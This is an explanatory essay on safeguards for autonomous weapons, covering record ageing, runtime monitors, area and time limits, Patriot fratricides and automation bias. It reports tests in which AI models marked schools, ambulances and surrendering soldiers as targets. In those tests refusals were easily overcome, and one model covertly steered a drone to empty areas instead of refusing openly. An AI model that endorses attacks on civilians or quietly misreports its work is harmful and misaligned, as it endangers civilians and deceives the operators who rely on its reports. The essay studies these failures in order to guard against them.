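Arkin's governor would probably have allowed the attack. It would have checked for a prohibition, identified the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, matched it to an order to attack such facilities, and given permission. To prevent this, the governor would need to treat a record's age as evidence that the record may be wrong. Suppose that 2% of military sites pass into civilian use each year. A record that was certainly right when it was made then has about a 17% chance of being wrong after nine years (1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.17). If an attack requires at least 0.99 confidence that the site is military, the record alone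 is not enough after about six months, and someone has to look at the site again.

The Los Angeles Times reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that searches the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target, and that it has already caught some anomalies. Such a check is useful only if the software can tell a school from a barracks in a recent picture.

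### What current models mark as targets

The evaluation company Vals AI tested that ability with pictures of Minab. In Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov describe three sets of experiments covering 14 current models. These are general-purpose models that companies sell to the public, not weapon software.

For the drone test, the researchers built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine with trenches, villages, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They took images from almost 200 camera positions and asked the models to mark military targets. For the satellite test, they asked each model 32 times to identify military objectives in real images of the area around the Minab school. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that the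 images dated from 2024 and 2025, long after the wall was built, and that one showed children in a playground.

The table gives the results for six of the models when the researchers simply asked, with no cover story:

| Model | Drone images: marked at least one target of any kind | Satellite images: marked the school |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 41% |
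| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 79% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 0% |

The middle column counts any mark, including one on a tank, so it measures how willing a model was to pick targets, not how often it picked civilians. The evidence about protected people in the drone images consists of examples. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 separate civilians. Several models marked surrendering soldiers.

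The school column is more informative because every mark there was wrong. Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of its 32 attempts. A model that never marked it in 32 attempts could still have a true error rate of up to about 9%, since at that rate it would make no errors about one time in twenty. A model can also avoid marking a school by marking nothing at all, and the drone results suggest that OpenAI's models were much less likely to pick targets in general. The models with no marks avoided the error, but this is weak evidence that they recognised the school.

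Vals did not measure battlefield accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in real military systems. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a Bloomberg story, adds that the researchers left out legal checks and human oversight and had no access to the versions of models made for governments. Most of the drone images were artificial. Anthropic said that the uses in the study clearly break its rules, that it was already developing more safeguards, and that today's best AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The models rarely refused, and the researchers found the refusals easy to overcome.

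The wording of the task may matter as much as the model's ability to interpret images. The researchers asked for military objectives in an area with a real military compound, and a model that treats this as an instruction to find as many as possible will tend to include the building next door. Asking "Is there any sign that civilians use this building?" might produce a better answer from the same model and picture. Vals didn't test this, but a check before an attack should include this kind of question. If planners had instead used Vals's prompts to ask Opus 5.5 to confirm the list for Minab, it would have endorsed the mistake more often than not.

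Results like these also date quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of satellite responses, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. The Vals researchers link the change in Claude to a new version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave and no longer stresses peacefulness. That explanation is plausible but untested, and much else changed between the two models. An army that installed the newer model as a routine update would have ended up with a system that behaved very differently.

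Large models are still too slow to steer an attack drone directly, but Albeu reports that the researchers worry people might use them to label footage for training smaller models that fit on a drone. If the large model labels medics as targets, the small one will learn to do the same.

### Civilian targets in simulated wars

In the Vals tests, a model that marked an ambulance may have failed to recognise it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, removed most of that doubt by giving the models their options in words. He tested the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. The models acted for the countries involved and chose from a catalogue of actions over several turns.

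Drinkall, a researcher at the University of Oxford, used four measures. The civilian target rate covers attacks on civilian objects, which the law forbids. The dual-use target rate covers attacks on things that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as some bridges and power stations. These can be lawful targets, so a high rate is a warning sign, not proof of a violation. The other two measures are the average and maximum "simulated non-combatant casualty value", a figure for the civilian harm associated with the strikes a model chose.

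All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates that ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. The difference between models was large:

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Average casualty value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 17.6 |

Across the models, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This increase is harder to judge than the civilian strikes, because a deliberate attack on a civilian object is unlawful on any turn. The law permits more incidental harm for a greater military advantage, and targets may have greater military value once a war has escalated.

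Drinkall calls the study a proof of concept and doesn't claim that it predicts how specially adapted military systems would behave. His models are now old, and they were making simulated decisions about national strategy, which is very different from a drone choosing between two lorries. But the experiment isolates a failure that better sensors can't fix, because the models had the facts that Arkin's governor would need and chose the forbidden action anyway. A governor with a rule that removed civilian objects from the options would have prevented every one of those strikes.

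### Should a weapon be able to refuse an order?

Letting a governor block a machine's own proposal is fairly uncontroversial, but letting it block a person's is more contentious. Suppose an operator orders an attack on a vehicle that the software classifies as an ambulance. The weapon could attack, ask the operator to confirm, or refuse.

Soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly illegal orders, and software can at least state that rule. Straight Arrow News' *The military's new AI says 'hypothetical' boat strike scenario 'unambiguously illegal'* describes an exchange with a Pentagon chatbot based on Google's Gemini. A user asked about a commander who has a boat destroyed and then orders a second missile to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The chatbot replied that a service member would have to disobey the second order. But the chatbot only gives advice, and the user had already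 told it that the two people were survivors. A weapon would have the harder task of recognising them as survivors from an image of smoke and debris.

The best argument for refusal is that it would limit commanders' power. Large atrocities have usually needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom have resisted. During the My Lai massacre of 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and a group of fleeing villagers and got the villagers out. A commander with a thousand obedient drones doesn't need that cooperation. Weapons that refused to attack people with their hands up would restore a small part of the resistance that automation removes, and nobody could use the threat of a court martial to make them comply.

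However, most refusals might be mistakes. Suppose commanders give 1,000 orders to attack, of which five are unlawful. The software refuses four of those five, but also refuses 2% of the lawful orders, which is about 20. Five out of every six refusals are then wrong. If an unlawful attack is 100 times as bad as a missed engagement, the check is still well worth having, because the four attacks it prevents are as bad as 400 missed engagements and it causes only 20. But operators will judge the software by how often its refusals are wrong, and may learn to override them without looking, in which case the check won't prevent any unlawful attacks.

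Some forces would also paint a red cross on an ammunition lorry, or pretend to surrender in order to kill, if they knew that the opposing drones always held fire in response. Both acts are war crimes. People fall for these tricks too, but a trick that works on one drone will work on all its copies.

Some lawyers and officers object on principle to weapons that block illegal attacks. The law places its duties on people, and a commander who knows that the weapon has this safeguard may come to assume that any attack it allows is legal. At Minab, such a weapon would have allowed the attack simply because its database contained nothing to rule it out.

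A state may also not want its weapons to obey restrictions that a private company chose. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in 2026 over the terms on which the military could use Claude. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) think that companies' "red lines" set a very low bar because they focus on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons. The public has reason to be wary of both companies and governments, because companies aren't accountable to voters, and a government that could quietly delete the rule about surrender from every drone would have the obedient force that refusal is meant to prevent.

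The third Vals experiment shows how badly refusal can work when nobody has designed it. The models looked at a series of about 30 drone images and reported whether people were visible. After each report of a person, the next image showed the same place after a strike, with bodies on the ground. Given plain instructions, GPT-6 Astra stopped cooperating at around the seventh round and Opus 5.5 at around the eighteenth, while five other models carried on to the end, according to Albeu. In one run that NDTV describes, Opus 5.5 refused to continue only after it had helped to identify four adults and two small children, too late to protect them.

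In a version of the test where the model also steered the drone, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon began to send the drone only to places where there was nobody to find, rather than refusing. In a real operation, the commander would have concluded that the area was empty and might then have sent troops into it, or shelled it in the belief that no civilians were there. If a weapon is going to refuse, it has to do so openly, before the attack, and give a reason that a person can check.

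Arkin's design meets this requirement better than the language models did. The governor reports which prohibition blocked the attack, and the operator can override it by explicitly accepting responsibility, which leaves a record for investigators. Requiring a second person to agree would make a reflexive override less likely but would cause delay. Basing refusals only on the few facts that sensors can establish fairly well, such as the markings on an ambulance or a pair of raised hands, would leave judgements of proportionality to people. None of this would restrain a government that wanted to commit atrocities, because it could buy weapons without a governor.

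## Limits and monitors that contain a weapon's errors

Arkin's governor can block a wrongful attack only if the classifier's output is correct, and no classifier is always correct. Engineers can instead limit the harm a weapon can do when its learned part is wrong. Shipbuilders similarly divide a hull into watertight compartments so that one hole doesn't sink the ship.

Designers contain a weapon's errors mainly with limits and runtime monitors. Limits restrict what, where, when and how often the weapon may attack. A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler program that watches the weapon in operation and can block its actions. Both work best when they don't rely on the weapon's target classifier, because otherwise its mistakes will get past them.

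### How much harm one fault can do

Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do between the start of a failure and a person's correction of it. This depends partly on how hazardous the task is. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one armed with a taser, and one that hunts people puts civilians at greater risk than one that hunts radars. Damage potential also depends on how long a person needs to correct the fault, and on how many attacks the weapon's speed, ammunition and range allow in that time.

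Suppose a weapon can attack every 10 seconds, carries 20 munitions and starts to mistake buses for tanks on a busy road. If its operator stops it after a minute, it makes about 6 wrongful attacks. If nobody can intervene, it makes all 20 and runs out of ammunition after 3 minutes and 20 seconds. An operator who needs five minutes to notice the problem therefore prevents nothing. Copies of the weapon will probably share the flaw, so the total can be far higher:

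| When someone stops the weapons | Wrongful attacks by one weapon | Wrongful attacks by 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 minute | 6 | 300 |
| After 2 minutes | 12 | 600 |
| Never | 20 | 1,000 |

These are worst cases in which every attack is wrong, and they don't measure how likely the failure is. But engineers can count munitions much more easily than they can estimate how often a rare fault occurs.

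The longer and farther a weapon can fly, the more likely it is to encounter a wrong target. The American HARM missile and Israel's Harpy both home in on radar signals. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, towards a radar whose position its user already knows or suspects, while the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. If both mistook civilian radars for military ones, the Harpy would be much more likely to come across one. Either weapon could destroy only one radar, because it destroys itself in the attack. Scharre also considers a hypothetical reusable drone with several missiles, which might roam for 8 to 24 hours and hit several wrong targets in one flight.

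A faulty weapon can hinder friendly troops even if it never fires. Scharre compares it to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys commands. Troops would have to stay out of the weapon's reach until it ran out of fuel or a timer disarmed it.

### Limits on area, time, target type and number

Each kind of limit prevents some wrongful attacks and causes some missed engagements:

| Limit | What it prevents | What it misses | Targets the weapon may lose |
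|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Attacks outside the boundary | Errors inside it | Those that drive away |
| Duration | Attacks after conditions have changed | Errors in the first minutes | Those that appear late |
| Target type | Attacks on objects the classifier puts in other categories | Objects it puts in the wrong category | New or disguised equipment |
| Number of attacks | Long runs of errors | The first few errors | The later part of a large enemy attack |

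An American weapon called LOCAAS shows how hard it can be to choose a weapon's search area. Its developers wanted it to find mobile missile launchers, which fire and then drive off to hide. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy any object that matched its library of approved targets. It did well in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Pentagon leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the search covered a larger area or lasted longer. A data link to an operator could have reduced the risk, but it would have added costs and given an enemy something new to attack.

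Shrinking the area a weapon searches reduces its mistakes but lets a moving target escape sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five civilian vehicles per square mile and the classifier mistakes 1% of them for launchers. In 62 square miles, the weapon would examine 310 civilian vehicles and mistake about three for launchers. In 6 square miles, it would examine 30 and probably mistake none. But a launcher driving straight out from the centre at 40 miles per hour would leave the larger area in less than seven minutes and the smaller one in about two.

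Limits on duration matter because a user's knowledge goes out of date. The ICRC wants users to allow for every relevant change they could reasonably foresee between activation and strike, which is much easier for the next half-hour than for the next ten hours. A time limit is also easy to enforce because it doesn't need a very accurate clock. The Patriot's clock at Dhahran lost a third of a second in 100 hours, which ruined its tracking, but an error that size would hardly matter when stopping a weapon after 30 minutes.

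Limiting a weapon to certain types of target works well if nothing similar is nearby. From 1979, the US Navy had a deep-water mine called CAPTOR, which released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. CNAS considers the mine's risk extremely low because it ignored surface ships, no civilians were at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were.

On land this kind of limit is weaker. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, argues that target profiles can't prevent unlawful attacks on their own, since fighters and civilians may use the same kind of truck. The ICRC would therefore allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, because their legal status rarely changes between the weapon's activation and its strike. Even then, the limit applies to the category the classifier reports,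 so it wouldn't stop the weapon from attacking a bus classified as a tank.

A cap on the number of attacks doesn't depend on recognition. If the weapon with 20 munitions had to get an operator's approval after every two attacks, one fault could cause only two wrongful attacks before the operator checked. Fifty drones with the same fault could still make 100 wrongful attacks. They could share a single cap only if they could communicate, which an enemy may prevent, so a commander who wants a firm limit has to launch fewer of them. A cap of two would also be too low for a ship that faces 20 missiles at once.

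Armed forces can also try to keep civilians away from the weapon. SIPRI describes fences and signs around minefields, and radio warnings that keep civilian aircraft and ships clear of air defences. The fences failed to protect civilians from anti-personnel mines. The ICRC wants a treaty that would keep autonomous weapons out of places where civilians are present and limit the weapons' targets and the duration, area and scale of their use. States have agreed only to spend two more years developing an instrument, which may or may not be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

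### What the American directive asks of designers

The Department of Defense's directive requires a weapon to keep to the limits its commander and operator intended, and to stop or ask an operator when it can't. The directive sets no maximum area, duration or number of attacks. For example, a weapon sent to destroy tanks in one valley before six o'clock must stop or ask if it is still searching at six or has followed a tank to the edge of the valley. SIPRI notes that some existing weapons cancel the mission, deactivate or destroy themselves in situations their programming doesn't allow.

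The directive's other design requirements cover the rest of the weapon's life:

- The design and the plan for using the weapon must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.
- The hardware and software must resist tampering and hacking.
- Trained operators must be able to see the weapon's status and know how to switch its functions on and off.
- The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain its technology and data sources.
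- Someone must watch for changes in its surroundings, data inputs or use that could cause failures.
- Engineers must be able to reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Senior officials check most of these points before they approve a new kind of autonomous weapon. The directive also adopts a general principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate an AI system that behaves in unintended ways.

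The rule about the commander's intentions depends on the weapon's ability to detect that it has departed from them. The weapon can use a clock to detect that it is six o'clock and a navigation system to detect where the valley ends. But if it has classified a bus as a tank, all its readings are consistent with a permitted attack, and nothing triggers the duty to stop. Rapid reprogramming can't help until a person learns of the error, and by then the weapon may have attacked the bus.

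### How a simple controller takes over from a complex one

Engineers have a well-tested way to enforce limits on flight. Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s and called it Simplex. It lets an aircraft use a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, alongside a simple one that engineers can. For a drone that must stay inside a boundary, it works roughly like this:

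1. The complex controller, which may be a trained network, proposes the next movement.
2. The monitor reads the drone's position, speed and heading.
3. It calculates whether the simple controller could still keep the drone inside the boundary after that movement.
4. If so, it lets the movement go ahead.
5. If not, it blocks the movement, and the simple controller turns the drone back.

The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the boundary. At 30 metres per second, a drone that banks at 45 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 92 metres, so it needs at least that much room if it is heading straight for the edge. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone can travel another 3 metres between checks. With 20 metres added for position errors, the simple controller must take over about 115 metres from the edge, or sooner in a strong wind.

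Simplex reduces what engineers have to verify to the monitor, the simple controller and the switch between them. Whatever command the complex controller issues, the drone will still turn back in time. Sha cited the Boeing 777 as a similar design, because it has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's. Some F-16 fighters carry a system that compares the aircraft's path with a map of the ground and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to crash. The system has saved several pilots who had passed out or become disoriented. Its designers made it wait until almost the last moment, because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them.

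The guarantee holds only if the measurements are right. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite navigation signals could make the monitor calculate that a drone is inside its boundary when it is miles outside. If the complex controller uses the same receiver, the false signals mislead both systems at once, which is called a common-mode failure. A second way to measure position, such as a camera that compares the ground with stored images, makes this deception harder but the monitor more complex.

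### Why target identity has no simple check

Simplex needs a quantity the monitor can measure, a permitted range engineers can write down in advance, and a simple action that leads back to safety. Position and speed easily meet the first two conditions, but whether an object is a tank does not, because any program that determines this is another classifier. If that program were simple and reliable, engineers would use it instead of the complex one. They could add a second trained network, but they couldn't verify it as they can a boundary check, and it might share the first network's weaknesses.

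Simple measurements can still rule some objects out. An object 12 metres long is too long to be a tank, even one with its gun pointing forward, so a length check would protect most city buses. It would protect lorries less well, because many are about as long as tanks. If a length check blocked 60% of the wrongful attacks and 2% of the correct ones, the tank detector that made 9.5 correct and 9.9 wrongful attacks per 1,000 objects would instead make 9.3 correct and 4.0 wrongful ones. That is a big improvement for a simple check, but more than a quarter of the attacks would still be wrongful.

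In air defence, a simple check such as speed may be enough. An object approaching a warship at twice the speed of sound can't be an airliner, though it might be a friendly fighter. Scharre describes another useful check in C-RAM, a system that protects American bases from rockets and mortar shells. C-RAM automatically creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft. This check needs only the positions of friendly aircraft, which C-RAM's radars track more precisely than its operators could, and doesn't depend on recognising a rocket. No equivalent check protects civilians on a road, because the people who launch the weapon often don't know they are there and civilians don't broadcast their positions.

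The third condition, that a simple action restores safety, is also doubtful, because blocking the weapon's own attack may be disastrous for a ship under fire.

### Detecting unfamiliar objects

A monitor may be able to detect that an object is unlike anything in the training data, though it can't verify that the object is a tank. The weapon can then abstain instead of relying on a classifier score that may be meaningless. The simplest test treats a low top score from the classifier as a sign that the object is unfamiliar. Engineers commonly set the cutoff so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measure how many unfamiliar images also pass.

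In a 2018 paper, Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant tried this with a network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles. When they used the top score alone, 34.7% of the unfamiliar images passed. They cut the share to 4.3% by changing the softmax formula to spread the scores more evenly and adjusting each image slightly before the network classified it.

Suppose a weapon examines 1,000 objects, of which 50 are unfamiliar. About two of the 50 would pass with the better method, compared with about 17 using the top score alone. Both methods would reject about 48 of the 950 familiar objects, probably including some real targets.

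Results are worse when the unfamiliar objects resemble familiar ones. In the 2023 benchmark OpenOOD v1.5, the top-score test ranked an unfamiliar image of this kind as stranger than a familiar one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers have since found better methods, but a weapon will often face this harder case, and mistaking a tractor for a tank is more dangerous than mistaking a cat for one.

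An enemy can also benefit from the test. In 2024, Russian crews began covering tanks with large sheet-metal sheds to protect them from drones. A weapon that held fire on unfamiliar objects might have spared these tanks until engineers added pictures of them to the training data. The test also can't protect people who look familiar, such as a surrendering soldier.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It was one of about six that flew towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line, with no radio link to their operators, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The best account of the strike is Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), a New York Times investigation. The operators had programmed the route to that station, and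 the drones carried terrain images that helped them stay on course. The software chose only the final target, most likely the propane tanks.

The drone did not reach the tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that it failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station, hit the wall of a block of flats and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii, died of their injuries.

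The evidence that the drone chose its own target is fairly strong but incomplete. Ukrainian investigators found no antennas for contacting an operator, and they recovered the code with its target types from a small, unencrypted Nvidia computer. Reporters photographed such computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The account of that drone's software therefore rests on Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them.

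Several of the measures in this section would have made no difference. The drone crashed on its way to its first target, so a time limit would not have helped. One warhead killed all three people, so neither would a cap on attacks. A test for unfamiliar objects would not have helped because the drone failed in flight, not in recognizing objects.

The ICRC's proposed limit on target types could have prevented the strike by excluding propane tanks at a petrol station, which are not military by nature. But people had put the tanks on the target list. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks in the city, as well as at military recruitment centres.

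An area limit that kept the drone out of populated places could also have worked. A tight boundary around the petrol station would not have been enough, because the flats were so close. An area limit has to leave room for a crash and the blast, as well as the intended attack.

The crash is the kind of error that Simplex handles best. A monitor with a map of building heights might have made the drone climb over the flats or turn away. But if it had climbed, it would probably have gone on to hit propane tanks at a petrol station, which could have killed more people. A monitor that only keeps a weapon flying safely also makes it more likely to complete the attack its user planned.

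Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a drone had any of these limits. Investigators can estimate a drone's range and count its warheads from the wreckage, but a boundary or a target list exists only in software. They could read the software in Zaporizhzhia because it was unencrypted. A drone's user can also change the boundary or target list before the next launch.

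## Human operators as a safeguard

No simple monitor can confirm that an object is a legitimate target, so armed forces often give that job to a person. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The person notices mistakes that the software misses.
2. The person has time to act before the weapon does harm.
3. The person has the authority and the means to stop the attack.
4. The person errs independently of the software, so both are rarely wrong about the same object.

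If all four conditions hold, the benefit can be large. Scharre calls the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon a natural fail-safe. The tank detector made 9.5 correct attacks and 9.9 wrongful ones per 1,000 objects. Suppose a person must approve each attack, and wrongly approves 5% of civilian objects and wrongly rejects 10% of real targets. If these errors are independent of the detector's, wrongful attacks fall to about 0.5 and correct ones to about 8.6. But a lorry that the detector misclassifies as a tank may also look like one to a person. If the person approves half of the civilian objects that the detector flags, about five wrongful attacks remain.

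### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, although people were in a position to prevent both attacks.

The first was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot's computer classified the descending plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for these missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent the plane an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) request and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. The battery needed human approval to fire, and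 the crew gave it, killing both airmen.

The Tornado's encrypted IFF had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other traffic. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to impact at three minutes. US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

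To get a second look before any launch, commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that even a Patriot in automatic mode couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to radar interference. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either didn't know or had forgotten, so readying the launchers caused the first available one to fire. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, seems to have found a US Navy F-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

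An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, thought the reprimand was unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, blamed three shortfalls for the incidents. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence units shared too little information. And Patriot's largely automatic way of operating was suited to heavy missile attacks, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, almost certainly with success. Patriot therefore made two wrongful attacks in 41,000 friendly flights, or two in 11 engagements. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years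 of MANPRINT on Patriot*, uses the second figure, 18%, which the Army found unacceptable. Both figures are correct, and they differ so much because very few of the objects overhead were hostile. A crew that kept this base rate in mind would have had good reason to doubt the symbol.

### Do people notice the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it carefully enough. It can lead people to follow bad advice, as the Tornado's attackers did. It can also lead them to do nothing because the machine has raised no alarm, like the staff at Central Command who expected Maven to flag outdated information. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

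In the most relevant recent experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to classify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, the cadets received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either an AI or a human analyst and made it right or wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 young people with some university education from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

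In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets, or about one wrong recommendation in 12, and 18.2% for the public. In practice, cadets would accept more wrong recommendations than this, because the figures count only changed answers and so leave out cadets who had already made the same error as the AI.

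The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably much too high as a measure of algorithm aversion. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of all these rounds, which should give about 524 trials with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include cadets who kept an answer that the AI had agreed with. Kahn and colleagues say they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

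Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the source as thoroughly tested, and 4.6% of the time when they described it as still in testing. Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. The researchers take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested system is generally sensible, but in this experiment the "tested" source was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding only to a description, similar to the assurances the Patriot crews had heard.

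Real operators may do worse than the cadets. Nobody in the experiment was in danger, and a session lasted about 12 minutes. The cadets had to give their own answer before they saw the recommendation, while the Patriot crew saw the computer's answer first. The experiment also did not test whether people overlook things when the machine raises no alarm.

Other evidence suggests that automation bias depends heavily on the person and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for well-trained crews, but it may not apply when they have only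 a minute to save their own lives.

Accurate automation can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people accept more bad advice from consistently accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varies. Suppose engineers reduce a classifier's errors from 50 per 1,000 objects to 10, but the share of errors that the operator misses rises from 20% to 60%. Uncaught errors then fall from 10 to 6. The upgrade is still worthwhile, but a planner who assumed that the operator would stay equally alert would have expected only 2.

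Boredom also makes operators less vigilant. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre after the invasion, described a Patriot crew's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay vigilant under those conditions.

### Approving an attack or interrupting it

Semi-autonomous and supervised arrangements differ most when the person does nothing. Without approval the weapon holds fire, whereas without an interruption it attacks.

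| Situation | A person must approve | A person can interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| The person is distracted | The target may escape | A wrongful attack goes ahead |
| An enemy jams the link | The weapon can't attack new targets | Nobody can stop the weapon unless its fallback does |
| The attack must begin within seconds | Approval may come too late | The first shot may come before the person understands it |
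| Many targets appear at once | Requests pile up | The person can check only a few |

A weapon that needs an operator's approval for each attack tends to fail by missing engagements, while one that an operator only supervises tends to fail by making wrongful attacks. If a supervised weapon loses its link to the operator, it operates autonomously until the link returns. Designers can prevent this by making permission to attack expire when the link is lost, much as a train brakes when its driver releases the dead man's handle. If a drone may attack only while it receives a signal from its operator, jamming makes it hold fire, so it misses engagements just as it would if it needed approval for each one.

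Time pressure is harder to design around. Suppose a weapon fires three seconds after it classifies an object, and its supervisor needs eight seconds to notice, understand and press a button. If the weapon is a gun, the supervisor can't prevent the first burst and can only limit further harm. If it fires an interceptor that flies for 20 seconds and can be aborted, as a Patriot's can, the supervisor has enough time to stop it.

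Fast attacks can leave too little time for a person to approve each launch. Suppose a missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second first appears 20 kilometres away, and the defenders must launch at least eight seconds before impact. A person then has at most 12 seconds to approve. If five such missiles arrive together, that leaves 2.4 seconds for each. Hawley, despite his criticism of Patriot, accepts that these mass attacks require near-autonomous defences. He adds that operators who trust the machine too little can also cause a defence to fail. In a mass attack, the only meaningful approval is the decision to switch on the automatic mode, which somebody makes before any targets appear.

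Approval can also become a formality. Hawley thinks an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its mode. The crew that shot down the Tornado had to approve the attack, and did so based on the computer's symbol. The F-18 case shows that people may also not know whether a weapon needs approval to fire. The officer at headquarters gave an order that would have been harmless if the batteries had needed approval.

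The default may also affect how responsible people feel. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. A supervisor may therefore feel worse about approving a wrongful attack than about failing to stop one, which is a modest argument for requiring approval wherever there is time for it.

Human operators also need enough authority to act. After a Patriot battery shot down the friendly F-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for operators to request permission, so Hawley judged that the order took Patriot out of the war. By luck, no more missiles came. Operators may also be reluctant to use their authority to stop an attack. A junior operator who aborts an interceptor on a hunch will be held responsible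 for the deaths if the missile turns out to be real, and may reasonably prefer to let the computer decide.

### The *Vincennes* and Petrov

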